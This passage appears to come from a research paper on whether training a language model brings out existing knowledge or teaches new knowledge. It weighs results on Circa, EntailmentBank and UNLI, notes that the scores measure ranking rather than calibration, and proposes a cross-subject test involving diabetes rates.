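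The improvement on Circa is better evidence that training can bring out knowledge, because no Circa examples were in the training data. Rescaling alone can't explain it either, since stretching or shifting all the estimates leaves their order unchanged. But the model may have learned something new about judging plausibility from the other rankings. The same doubt applies to EntailmentBank, since the labels from larger models could pass on knowledge that the smaller model lacked. Some of the reference labels also came from language models, which favours a model trained to imitate them.

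None of these scores measures calibration. They measure only whether the model ranks items in the right order or chooses the correct answer, and most of the labels are human judgments rather than frequencies. On UNLI, the trained model agreed with the human labels better than people did in an earlier study, where their rank correlation was 0.727. This shows that the model predicts annotators' judgments well, but annotators can be wrong about how common something is.

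Training on one subject and testing on another would help separate the two explanations. If a model trained only on questions about weather and sport became better at stating diabetes rates by age and income, those rates could not have come from that training. Plečko and colleagues' training on stories about survey respondents couldn't settle this, because the stories came from the same surveys as the test questions. The test would also need to score the differences between groups, because learning to give less extreme percentages on weather questions could by itself bring the model's diabetes figures closer to the truth.
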